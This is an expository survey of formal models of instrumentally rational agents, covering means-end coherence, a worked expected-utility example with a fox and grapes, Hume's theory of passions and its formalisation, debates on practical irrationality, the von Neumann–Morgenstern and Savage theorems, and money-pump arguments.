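# Formal models of instrumentally rational agents and goal-directed behaviour

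## Ends, means and satisfaction: what a model of an instrumental agent contains

An agent is instrumentally rational when it takes suitable means to its ends, whatever those ends are. An end, or goal, is what the agent pursues for its own sake. A traveller who wants to see Alaska and books a passage there shows instrumental rationality, and so does a burglar who picks a good crowbar. The idea comes from the philosophy of practical reason, the study of how agents should decide what to do, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built formal models on it. Such a model specifies what the agent believes, what it wants, and how it chooses on that basis. The models differ most in whether the agent can act only on the world or also on itself, by changing what it desires, prefers or feels.

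A model of an instrumental agent describes the choice of means and is compatible with any view about whether ends can be rational. Philosophers use "instrumentalism" for a stronger doctrine, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the claim that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. *Rational Powers in Action I*, an outline of a theory of instrumental rationality, gives the example of a man intent on putting up a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his backyard. The project may be stupid, but the theory concerns only whether he pursues it coherently and efficiently.

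### Having a reason and being coherent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes two questions about what it would be rational for someone to do: what does she have reason to do, and what would make her attitudes and actions fit together? Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything, and mistakes the petrol in a bottle for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic coheres with her desire and her belief. But if reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to do it, because it will not get her a gin and tonic. The answers to the two questions can also differ because of the end itself. Suppose a madman wants nuclear war above all else and knows that pressing a button will start one. It is coherent for him to intend to press it, but whether he ought to depends on whether reasons come from desires or from what is valuable independently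 of them.

The central coherence requirement, which philosophers call means-end coherence, is that an agent intend the means it believes necessary for an end it intends. An agent violates it if, at one time, it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The requirement is worded narrowly so that it does not demand too much. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can refuse to fly if she thinks she could also go by sea. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain. A new doctoral student need not intend today to file the paperwork due in five years.

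The coherence requirement doesn't specify which attitude must change. Take a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If coherence obliged him to adopt the means, his ambition alone would oblige him to plan a murder. John Broome and others therefore read the requirement with "wide scope", so that the ruler must form the murderous intention, revise his belief, or give up the intention to stay in power. That reading has its own difficulties, but it is hard to deny that dropping an end restores coherence just as adopting the means does.

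Means-end coherence also takes no account of probability. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. If he accepts, however, he will almost certainly never write the review. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept, but many think that his poor prospects of finishing weaken the case for accepting, and saying by how much requires numbers.

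### The parts of a model

Suppose a fox wants a bunch of grapes hanging out of its reach. Its available acts are to jump, fetch a ladder or walk away. An act's result depends on the state of the world, meaning conditions outside the fox's control, such as whether the vine hangs low enough for a jump and whether the ladder is long enough. An act and a state together yield an outcome, such as getting the grapes after the trouble of a jump. Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces this division into acts, states and outcomes to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work.

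The fox also has beliefs about which act leads where, and the model expresses them as probabilities: 0.2 that a jump would succeed, 0.7 that the ladder would. It ranks the outcomes, and because some gaps in the ranking are wider than others, the ranking takes the form of numbers, or utilities. The grapes are worth 10, a jump costs 1, fetching the ladder costs 3, and walking away yields 0. The last part is a rule that selects an act. The standard rule multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the act with the highest total:

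EU(act) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oₘ)

Here the S's are the states and the O's are the outcomes that the act has in them.

| Act | Utility if it works | Utility if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 − 1 = 9 | −1 | 0.2 · 9 + 0.8 · (−1) = 1 |
| Fetch the ladder | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 | 0.7 · 7 + 0.3 · (−3) = 4 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the fox fetches the ladder. It ends up with either 7 or −3, and 4 is the weighted average of the two.

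The rule is a separate part of the model, and other rules lead to different choices with these same numbers. A fox that considered only the worst case would walk away, since 0 beats −1 and −3. One that considered only the best case would jump, since 9 beats 7. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of course notes, gives a good argument against worst-case reasoning. In its example, a hundred sheep have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote, and one sheep in a thousand dies even with it. In the worst case all the sheep die either way, so the worst-case rule gives the farmer no reason to treat them, and if the antidote costs anything, the rule favours not treating them.

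When an agent moves more than once, the rule has to select a strategy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation it may face. If the fox gets a second try, "fetch the ladder, and jump if that fails" is worth 4 + 0.3 · 1 = 4.3, provided that the ladder's failure has no bearing on the jump. The basic example allows only one attempt, so a strategy there is a single act.

Such a table must meet two conditions. First, the states must not depend on the acts. The same course notes describe a student who takes "will pass" and "won't pass" as states and finds that not studying is better in both, because the table ignores the effect of studying on whether one passes. Second, the outcomes must include everything that matters to the agent. Thoma cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which the description of an outcome is too coarse if adding some circumstance would make the agent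 like the outcome more or less. If a fox minds whether the crows see it fall off a ladder, for example, its table must distinguish falling when they see it from falling when they don't. The full table for any real decision would be enormous, so agents in practice use coarser ones and hope to get the same answer.

Not every theory starts from a ranking of outcomes. *Rational Powers in Action I* sorts theories by the attitudes they take as given, the attitudes or acts they produce, and the principles that lead from one to the other. On a familiar reading, decision theory takes preferences as given and produces choices. David Hume's theory starts from the passions, his word for desires and emotions. The theory that the essay defends takes intentional actions as given and also produces them, because most of what people pursue is indeterminate. Someone writing a book has not settled how long or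 how good it should be, or when it must be finished. The fox's 10 does not represent this indeterminacy. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues in general that a model isolates simple and robust patterns, and that leaving out detail is no objection to it. That seems right where the missing detail would not change the choice, but less convincing for ends that the agent fills in along the way.

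### Three uses of one model

The fox's table can also be used to prescribe what the fox should do, which is to fetch the ladder, given what it believes and wants. Thoma distinguishes between using the theory to make a decision and using it to judge one afterwards. It can be good for judging decisions but bad for making them. Agents who are poor at estimating expected utilities may do better with rough rules of thumb.

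The model can also describe a mechanism. The claim is then that foxes really do choose this way, perhaps by mentally weighing something like these quantities. Experiments could refute that claim. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak places the descriptive use largely within psychology.

An observer can also use the table to infer what the fox believes and wants from what it does. Suppose the observer knows the probabilities and the costs but not v, what the grapes are worth to the fox. Fetching the ladder beats walking away when 0.7v exceeds 3, or when v is above about 4.3, and it beats jumping when v is above 4. An observer who sees the fox fetch the ladder can therefore conclude only that v is above about 4.3. No value of v would explain a jump, because jumping beats walking away only when v is above 5 and beats the ladder only when v is below 4. If the fox jumps, the observer must attribute different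 beliefs or different costs to it, or stop treating it as a maximiser.

A system can be interpreted as an agent even if it does not represent a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) uses the term "as-if" agent for a system whose effects on its surroundings roughly match the decisions that some formal theory of rationality would prescribe. People speak of a forest fire as desiring to consume everything around it, and a glacier can uproot a young tree just as a football player can, but Barnard and Simon (2003) argue in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency* that a thing genuinely pursues a goal only if it can represent that goal. They admit that they cannot reliably distinguish purposive behaviour from behaviour that merely looks purposive. The fact that an interpretation fits a system's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the system's internal workings.

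### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The model attaches both probabilities and utilities to the fox, and the usual explanation of why the probabilities represent beliefs and the utilities represent desires is direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell the usual illustration, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match the shopping list, the man has made the mistake, but if it does not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they should fit the world, while desires are like the shopping list because the world has to change to fit them.

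Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. When an agent has a perception with the content that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to endure and to dispose the agent to make *p* true. When the fox sees its empty paws, for example, it stops believing that it has the grapes but still wants them.

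Sobel and Copp think that this fails for both beliefs and desires. A driver who sees puddles ahead on a hot road still believes that the road is dry, because she takes the puddles for an illusion. One could add that the agent must believe the perception, but that would explain belief in terms of belief. A fair-weather fan of the 49ers, an American football team, wants them to win only until they begin to lose. A person who grows content with never having seen Paris tends to lose the desire to see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) found little sign of consensus on what direction of fit literally is. *Pleasure and Desire* rejects direction of fit for desires altogether, arguing that desires represent the value of options and, like beliefs, can do so accurately or inaccurately.

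These problems are more serious for a definition of desire than for the models. A model needs no test for telling beliefs from desires, because the modeller has already assigned the roles. Evidence changes the probabilities, and in the standard case nothing the fox learns changes the utility of 10. But the fan and the contented non-traveller still pose a problem for models that hold utilities fixed, because those models cannot represent people who change what they want in response to how things are.

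### Three meanings of satisfaction

"Satisfaction" can mean fulfilment, in the sense that the desired state of affairs obtains. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on standard versions of the desire theory of well-being, the person need not know about it or feel anything. Heathwood also shows why it matters which desires one counts. A woman wants snow in the mountains only for her skiing trip, and it snows after she cancels. Her desire for snow is fulfilled, but she is no better off. Similarly, a fox that gets hold of a ladder does not yet have anything it wanted for its own sake.

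Felt satisfaction is the experience of having what one wants or of no longer lacking it. Fehige makes feeling part of desire itself. In his view, something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her, or at least leave her happier than picturing its absence. He places Plato, Locke and Schopenhauer, who tied desire to uneasiness and pain, in the same tradition. Feeling and fulfilment can easily occur without each other. For example, a fox that dreams of eating grapes may feel satisfied without having eaten any.

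Jeremy Bentham, whom Broome quotes in *Utility* (1991), used the word "utility" to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. *Lessons from economics* explains that in economic theory today, one thing has greater utility than another for a person if and only if the person prefers it. Utility in this sense is an index of preference and implies nothing about pleasure or self-interest.

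Philosophers disagree over whether the index also measures something in the mind, such as strength of desire. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, favours a psychological reading when the theory is used to describe agents, but does not extend this view to normative uses. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want everyday psychological explanations of choice should interpret preference in terms of behaviour.

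The disagreement seldom shows while the fox's wants stay the same. Eating the grapes fulfils its desire, presumably feels good, and has the highest utility. But the fox might also stop wanting grapes. Its desire has then gone unfulfilled, since the grapes are still on the vine, but it may feel better because the lack no longer bothers it. Its utilities have also changed, and grapes might now score 0 where they used to score 10. One cannot simply compare the two scores because, as Buchak notes, the zero point of a utility function is not a real fact about the agent. To say whether the fox has done well, one has to choose a standard: its earlier preferences, its current ones, or some combination. It is also unclear whether losing the want belongs in the table as a fourth act, beside jumping, climbing and leaving. Both questions can stay open for now.

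## Hume's agent: choice produced by changing passions

The utilities in the fox's table are given, with no account of why grapes score 10 or how they might come to score 0. David Hume's account of action, set out in 1739–40, addresses where desires come from and how they change. His agent's desires arise from pleasure and pain, and one feeling leads to another without the agent choosing it. An agent that tries to change its own desires needs a different model.

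### Reason and passion

In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason, as he understands it, works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic only serves an aim he already has. Knowledge of causes doesn't move us by itself either. We want an object because we expect pleasure from it, and we then come to want whatever we find by reasoning to be a cause of it. A fox that learns it can reach grapes with a ladder will want the ladder only if it wants the grapes.

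Having argued that reason alone cannot produce an action, Hume infers that it cannot oppose a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and if reason could supply that impulse, it could also produce an action by itself. An apparent struggle between reason and passion must therefore be a struggle between passions, and "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". People miss this because some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that we know them only by their effects and mistake them for reason. Calm passions can still be strong, and Hume takes the strength of mind we admire to be their victory over violent ones.

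He also denies that a passion can itself be unreasonable. Reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and only something that represents the world can be false. He thinks anger represents nothing, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall represents nothing. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose inadequate means because we are wrong about causes, but in both cases the fault lies in the judgment. Hume therefore holds that it is not unreasonable to accept "the destruction of the whole world" to spare one's finger a scratch, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good.

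This second argument is easier to challenge than the first, because anger, unlike a person's height, is usually about something and directed at someone. But Hume's argument that reason alone cannot move us does not need the premise that passions represent nothing.

### From passions to preferences

Economists usually start with a set of options and a preference relation over it. They may call an agent rational in any of three senses. Its preferences are complete if it can rank any two options, ties included. They are transitive if, whenever it likes x at least as much as y and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z. Its choices are compatible with its preferences if it always chooses what it prefers. Diaye and Lapidus argue in *A Humean Theory of Choice of which Rationality May Be One Consequence* (2005) that Hume's agent can acquire all three properties through the workings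 of its passions, so the theory doesn't have to assume them.

Hume's desire and aversion can be matched with preference, and his volition with choice. Desires for very different things are comparable because they all concern pleasure or pain, and to prefer x to y is to desire x more. The will adds nothing to desire except that action follows. Hume's agent therefore chooses what it most desires, so its choices are compatible with its preferences.

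Completeness is harder to establish. In the standard account, the options are given and the agent then ranks them. On this reading of Hume, an object that arouses neither desire nor aversion is not an option. Diaye and Lapidus therefore begin with the comparisons. The agent's passions yield a set of ordered pairs (x, y), each meaning that the agent desires x at least as much as y, and the options are the objects that appear in at least one pair. They call this set of options, S, the context of choice. If the fox's passions concern only grapes and berries, S contains only those, even if mushrooms grow nearby.

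They add two claims that they take from Hume's account of the imagination. The mind passes from one idea to another by resemblance, by contiguity (nearness in space or time) and by cause and effect, and these associations connect any two objects in S through a chain of comparisons. Associations also carry across a middle term. Writing x R y for "x is at least as desired as y", this becomes:

(x R y or y R x) and (y R z or z R y) ⇒ (x R z or z R x)

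If the fox can compare grapes with berries and berries with nuts, the formula implies that it can also compare grapes with nuts. Applying the formula repeatedly reduces any chain of comparisons to a direct one, so the fox can rank every pair in S. The formula does not determine how the fox ranks each pair, so its preferences need not be transitive.

The weak point is the move from association to comparison. The formula draws on a passage in which Hume discusses ideas that the imagination connects through a third, but one can connect two ideas without ranking their objects. The result is also narrower than ordinary completeness, as Diaye and Lapidus acknowledge, because it covers only the objects that the agent's passions have picked out. But their account avoids an old puzzle about optimising. If comparing options takes effort, an agent should first work out whether the comparison is worth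 making, then whether working that out is worth the effort, and so on without end. Hume's agent avoids this regress because the same movement of the imagination that presents the objects also ranks them, with no extra effort.

### How a new passion revises the options

Hume explains how passions change by what he calls the double relation. One passion causes another when their objects are associated and the two feelings resemble each other. For example, a man wants a fine suit because its beauty pleases him. When he thinks of the suit as his own, the idea of it leads to the idea of himself, and the pleasure of its beauty resembles the pleasure of pride, so he becomes proud. According to Hume, the pleasure of pride then strengthens the original desire.

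Diaye and Lapidus represent this as a series of steps. At step i the agent's passions deliver a new context Sᵢ with its own preferences. The algorithm adds the new objects to the stock of everything considered so far, X, and adds the new context and the enlarged stock to the list F of option sets over which the agent has settled choices:

Xᵢ = Xᵢ₋₁ ∪ Sᵢ
Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ ∪ {Sᵢ} ∪ {Xᵢ}

The agent then forms a general ranking over all of X, and the algorithm reconciles the local preferences with it. If the best option in the new context differs between the local preferences and the general ranking, the general ranking replaces the local preferences there. The algorithm removes a set from the list if the set contains the best option in all of X but its local preferences do not rank that option first. A removed set returns, with updated preferences, once its best option under the general ranking is the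 same as that of the larger sets on the list that contain it.

Suppose the man compares books with the suit and prefers the books. He then imagines owning the suit, pride strengthens his desire for it, and he thinks of a feast where he could wear it. In this new context, which contains the suit and the feast, he prefers the suit. His general ranking is now suit, books, feast. This conflicts with his earlier preference for books over the suit, so the algorithm removes that pair. Then an invitation arrives, and in his excitement he ranks the feast above the books. His general ranking has not changed, so it overrides the excitement and puts the books above the feast. Under the same ranking, he chooses the suit both from all three objects and from the books and the suit alone, so the removed pair returns with the suit ranked first.

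| Options | Choice after the first step | After pride | After the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, suit | Books | Struck off | Suit |
| Suit, feast | – | Suit | Suit |
| Books, feast | – | – | Books |
| All three | – | Suit | Suit |

In each column a single ranking accounts for every choice, which is what economists mean by rationalisable choice. Diaye and Lapidus prove that their algorithm ensures this at every step. It does so by keeping no conflicting choices on its list, even though someone watching the man in the example would have seen him favour the books over the suit and later the suit over the books. The general ranking is an input, assumed in the example, and Diaye and Lapidus find little in Hume about how the agent forms it.

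Transitivity arrives only when the revising stops. Hume describes a chain of feelings in which grief leads to anger, then to envy and malice, and finally back to grief, "till the whole circle be compleated". Diaye and Lapidus take this to mean that the passions eventually circulate without changing what the agent wants. Writing G(S, R) for the best options in S according to R, they state the condition as follows: there is a step n such that, for every later step i,

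Sᵢ ⊆ Xₙ ⇒ G(Sᵢ, R of Sᵢ) = G(Sᵢ, R of Xₙ)

Once the ranking is settled, the best option under any new passion about familiar objects is also the best option under the ranking. The man reaches this point after the invitation if his later passions all agree with his ranking. A new object, such as a horse, could restart the process, and the ranking he settles on depends on the order in which his passions came.

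They use this condition to derive a complete and transitive ranking, the kind that a utility function can represent. The proof also needs the assumption that the agent always has a best option, because stability alone does not produce transitivity. A man who prefers the suit to the books, the books to the feast and the feast to the suit could keep those preferences forever without violating the condition. Only the extra assumption excludes him, since he has no best option among the three.

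### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden answered in *Why rationality is not a consequence of Hume's theory of choice* (2005). He counts behaviour as non-rational when a person's choices systematically violate the consistency axioms of choice theory and the causal explanation of those choices could not credibly serve as a reason for them. He argues that the associations of ideas that Hume describes are liable to produce such behaviour, and controlled experiments have since found some of it.

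*Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* (Sugden, 2020) illustrates the point with Hume's remark that people are vain even about the climate they were born in. Someone enjoying a mild English summer day reads about extreme heat in southern Europe. He feels pleased with the English climate, remembers that he was born in England, and becomes proud of himself. These associations explain his pride but don't give him a reason to be proud. Rational choice theory, as Sugden describes it, treats the mind as a stock of preferences and beliefs that the agent consults, whereas Hume describes one passing mental state causing the next. If preferences are feelings, two of them can clash, but it is unclear what mistake the person who has them has made.

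Sugden's *Hume's non-instrumental and non-propositional decision theory* (2006) goes further, arguing that Hume denies that actions can be rational at all and that this is not a defect in his theory. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, by contrast, the philosopher Adrian Piper reads Hume as holding that we act rationally when we successfully use reason to realise our final ends, though reason cannot determine those ends. Hume's wording supports Sugden's reading, since he writes that passions, volitions and actions can be neither contrary nor conformable to reason. A theorist can still adopt Hume's psychology and add a standard of rationality that Hume's own theory does not include.

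In their reply, *Why rationality may be a consequence of Hume's theory of choice* (2005), Diaye and Lapidus restate Sugden's criterion in Humean terms as the non-revision of preferences. They point out that their model allows for revision, and that rationality appears once no further revision is necessary. This answers the objection if preferences settle into a consistent ranking, because only choices that break the axioms fail Sugden's test.

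Whether the passions settle is a psychological question, and Hume provides poor evidence that they do. On the same page of the *Treatise* as the line about the circle of passions, he claims that it is "impossible for the mind to fix itself steadily upon one idea". Diaye and Lapidus suggest that apparent failures of transitivity may reflect an observer's mistaken view of the agent's options, or some event that interrupted the process. Almost any inconsistent choice could be explained in these ways, which makes the stabilisation hypothesis hard to test. In *David Hume and Rationality in Decision-Making*, Lapidus makes the more modest claim that rationality is a possible outcome of the mind's dispositions, which is easier to accept.

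### Nearness in time

Desire follows the idea of a pleasure, and a vivid idea excites more desire than a faint one. Hume observes that a broken mirror at home concerns us more than a house on fire a hundred leagues away, and that a man who ignores talk of his condition in thirty years will listen to talk of tomorrow. Distance in time weakens an idea more than distance in space, because we can picture the parts of a space together but moments come one by one, which makes a distant date harder to imagine. The same good therefore excites a calm passion when it is remote and a violent one when it is near.

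Diaye and Lapidus formalise this effect in *Decision and Time from a Humean Point of View*. Contiguity gives the agent's desires a different structure from its pleasures, and they state alternative conditions under which its choices stay consistent over time or fail to. To take invented numbers, suppose a pleasure of 6 comes a month before a pleasure of 10, and the strength of a desire is the pleasure multiplied by a weight for nearness. The weight is 1 for now, 0.5 at one month, 0.40 at twelve months and 0.38 at thirteen. A year before the smaller pleasure, the agent's desires are 2.4 and 3.8, so it favours the larger one. When the smaller pleasure arrives, the desires are 6 and 5, so the agent takes it, even though neither pleasure has changed. If the weight instead fell by 30 per cent every month, the agent would favour the larger pleasure at every date.

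People foresee such reversals in themselves and dislike them, and Diaye and Lapidus consider this aversion a key part of Hume's explanation of why governments arise. Sugden finds a tension between Hume's discussion of justice, which treats the far-sighted preference as the true one and the short-sighted choice as an error, and his theory of mind, which contains only a succession of passions, none of which counts as the true preference.

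### Can Hume's agent act irrationally?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that the empiricist tradition cannot explain how the requirement to take the means to our ends guides us. Her example is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has made no factual mistake, and he agrees that a long life is the greater good.

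Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, presents the difficulty as a clash between two Humean theories. According to the Humean theory of action, agents do whatever maximises the expected satisfaction of their desires. According to the Humean theory of rationality, that is also the rational thing to do. Together these imply that everyone, including Howard, always acts rationally. Korsgaard traces the problem to Hume's identifying a person's end with what he wants most, and what he wants most with what he actually pursues, which makes it impossible for anyone to fail to pursue his ends.

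Hume could accept much of this. He himself writes that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason, and he could still criticise Howard for lacking strength of mind. Modern Humeans who want a theory of rationality need to say more than this.

Sinhababu's solution is to measure desire differently in the two theories. An agent's actions depend on the motivational force of its desires at the moment of action, while the rationality of those actions depends on the desires' dispositional strength, the more stable baseline we have in mind when we say what a sleeping person wants. Vivid images can push the force of a desire far above that baseline. Suppose Howard's desire for a long life has strength 10 and his aversion to injections has strength 4. If the thought of the needle triples the force of the aversion to 12, he refuses the treatment. His refusal is irrational because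 the injections would better satisfy his dispositional desires.

A smoker who is trying to quit provides some evidence for the distinction. He stays out of smoky bars because he knows the smoke would inflame his craving and he would give in. A stronger dispositional desire to quit explains why he takes this precaution, and the effect of the smoke explains why he would lapse without it.

Korsgaard anticipated a reply of this kind. She argues that if a person ought to follow what he "really wants" when tempted to do otherwise, those desires have a normative force that instrumental rationality cannot supply. Sinhababu answers that Humeans need to tie rationality to actual motivation only if they rely on one particular argument, according to which an action is rational only if the agent is most motivated to do it. He gives up that argument and rests the theory on how well it fits our intuitions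 about reasons. The smoker, for example, seems to have no more reason to smoke in a bar than while jogging. This makes the Humean position consistent, but it gives someone who does not share the intuitions little reason to favour the baseline over the craving.

Sugden's doubt about true preferences arises here because Sinhababu also lets one set of desires correct another. In the smoker's case, Sinhababu can point to the precautions, which show that the man sides with his desire to quit. Sinhababu would have much less evidence about a man who wanted to smoke when he was in bars, wanted to quit when he was at home, and never acted to protect either desire.

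## The expected-utility maximiser

Howard's desires had strengths of 10 and 4, and the fox's grapes had a utility of 10, but nothing so far explains what these numbers measure. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. In this model, utilities are derived from the agent's preferences and summarise them.

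### The axioms and the theorem

A gamble assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure thing is a gamble with only one possible outcome. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, for which four axioms are enough. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which Diaye and Lapidus tried to derive from Hume's psychology. Here they apply to gambles as well as objects. To state the other two, let X ≽ Y mean that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and let X ≻ Y mean that it strictly prefers X to Y. The gamble pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

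- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- Independence: X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0.

Someone who would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the sake of a good meal violates continuity.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires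 0.11 · u(1m) to exceed 0.10 · u(5m) + 0.01 · u(0), and the second requires the reverse. Within each pair, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is a million dollars in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, and independence implies that the shared outcome should not affect the choice.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u such that, for all gambles X and Y,

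X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o)

where the sums run over the outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in X.

Suppose the fox prefers grapes to berries and berries to nothing. To measure its utility for berries, an experimenter sets the utility of getting nothing at 0 and of grapes at 10. The experimenter then offers the fox a choice between berries for certain and a gamble that yields grapes with probability p and nothing otherwise, and raises p until the fox is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, berries have a utility of 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

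The values of 0 for nothing and 10 for grapes were arbitrary, like the zero and unit of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Starting with 20 and 50 instead would have given berries a utility of 0.6 · 50 + 0.4 · 20 = 38 and left the fox's choices unchanged. Calling grapes five-thirds as good as berries is therefore meaningless, because the ratio is 50 to 38 on the second scale. But the ratio between two differences is the same on both scales, and the step from berries to grapes is two-thirds as large as the step from nothing to berries.

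### Deriving beliefs as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, had already sketched a way to derive an agent's degrees of belief from its preferences. He first looked for a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself and considers as likely as not. Suppose a fox prefers grapes to berries. One bet gives it grapes if the proposition is true and berries if it is false, and a second bet swaps the prizes. If the fox is indifferent between the two bets, it must believe the proposition to degree one half. Ramsey used such even bets to construct a scale of utility, which he then used to measure other beliefs. Suppose grapes are worth 10 to the fox on this scale and getting nothing is worth 0. If the fox is indifferent between something worth 7 and a bet that yields grapes if the ladder is long enough and nothing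 otherwise, it believes to degree 0.7 that the ladder is long enough.

Leonard Savage turned this idea into a full theorem in 1954. His agent has preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. He derived a unique probability function and a utility function whose zero and unit are arbitrary from conditions on those preferences. The conditions are demanding because the agent must rank even acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings the same outcome in every state.

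In a 1965 book, Richard Jeffrey assigned both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, so he did not need Savage's separate categories of acts, states and outcomes. The desirability of an act is the average desirability of the ways things might go, weighted by how probable each is given the act. The student deciding whether to study can therefore use Jeffrey's model without first finding states that do not depend on what she does. The drawback is that an agent's preferences usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities.

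### What the theorem leaves open

These theorems concern the pattern of an agent's preferences, and many mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A fox that minimised the expected value of −u would make the same choices as one that maximised the expected value of u, and so would a fox that followed a well-chosen set of habits and calculated nothing. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat the utility function as external to the agent. The designer uses it to judge the agent's performance, and the agent may represent it internally but does not have to.

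Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that the agent pursues a feeling, since its utilities only summarise preferences. By contrast, Piper argues in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that classical utility theory turns all our particular ends into means to happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Deep friendship may always bring happiness, but someone who cultivates friends only for that reason is treating them as a means. The theorem leaves friendship as an end in itself.

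### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. Rabinowicz suggests in *Money Pump with Foresight* that if the ultimate function of preferences and beliefs is to determine how we act, we can criticise them on practical grounds, as money-pump arguments do. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one that aims to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. He finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an approximate one for continuity.

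Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, uses the example of a tenant who ranks three apartments by size, view and commute.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | C | B | A |
| View | B | A | C |
| Commute | A | C | B |

If she prefers whichever of two apartments is better in two respects out of three, she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose she has A and the rental agency offers to exchange it for B, then B for C. She accepts both offers. The agency then offers her A in exchange for C plus $25. She agrees, because having A instead of C is worth more than $25 to her, and ends up back in A with $25 less.

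A tenant who knows the sequence in advance can avoid the loss if the offers stop as soon as she refuses one. She works backwards from the last offer, where she would pay for A. If she took C at the second offer, she would therefore end up with A minus $25, and she would rather keep B. So she takes B at the first offer, refuses the second and loses nothing.

Foresight doesn't help her if the agency is persistent. Suppose it makes exactly three offers and repeats any that she refuses. She would accept whatever came last. If she takes B now, her later choices will lead her to A minus $25, because refusing the second offer would leave her with C in the end. If she refuses B now, her later choices will lead her to C. She prefers A minus $25 to C, so she accepts every trade and ends up with A minus $25. But this reasoning depends on her predictions about what she would do after refusing a trade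 that she should have accepted, and someone who has just chosen irrationally has less reason to trust her later choices.

Gustafsson constructs another pump to avoid this problem. The agency first asks the tenant for $25 to let her keep A. If she refuses, it offers C, and if she refuses that, it offers B. Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and if she refuses all three she keeps A for free. At the last offer she would take B over A. At the second she would therefore be choosing between C and B, and would take C. So at the first offer she is choosing between A minus $25 and C, and she pays. Because the recommended choice ends the sequence at once, the argument requires only that she be rational, and expect to be rational, at points she could reach without choosing irrationally. If her preferences would stay the same after a tiny improvement to the less preferred options, a longer version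 of the pump costs her more than a million dollars.

The argument also assumes that the tenant's preferences stay the same, and that she prefers A to C strongly enough to still prefer A after making some small payment. She must also choose at each point only by comparing the outcomes she can still get. A resolute agent doesn't choose this way. It selects a plan at the start, such as refusing everything, and carries it out even when it would prefer to deviate. Gustafsson thinks the resolute approach has problems once its details are worked out.

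### Thoma's condition

Thoma asks by what standard the tenant who pays $25 has done badly. The tenant's preferences between complete outcomes don't clearly make the payment a mistake, because for every outcome there is another she would rather have. She prefers A minus $25 to C, C to B, B to A, and A to A minus $25. Thoma's view is that we think the tenant has failed because we are judging her by more basic desires, such as her desire for money.

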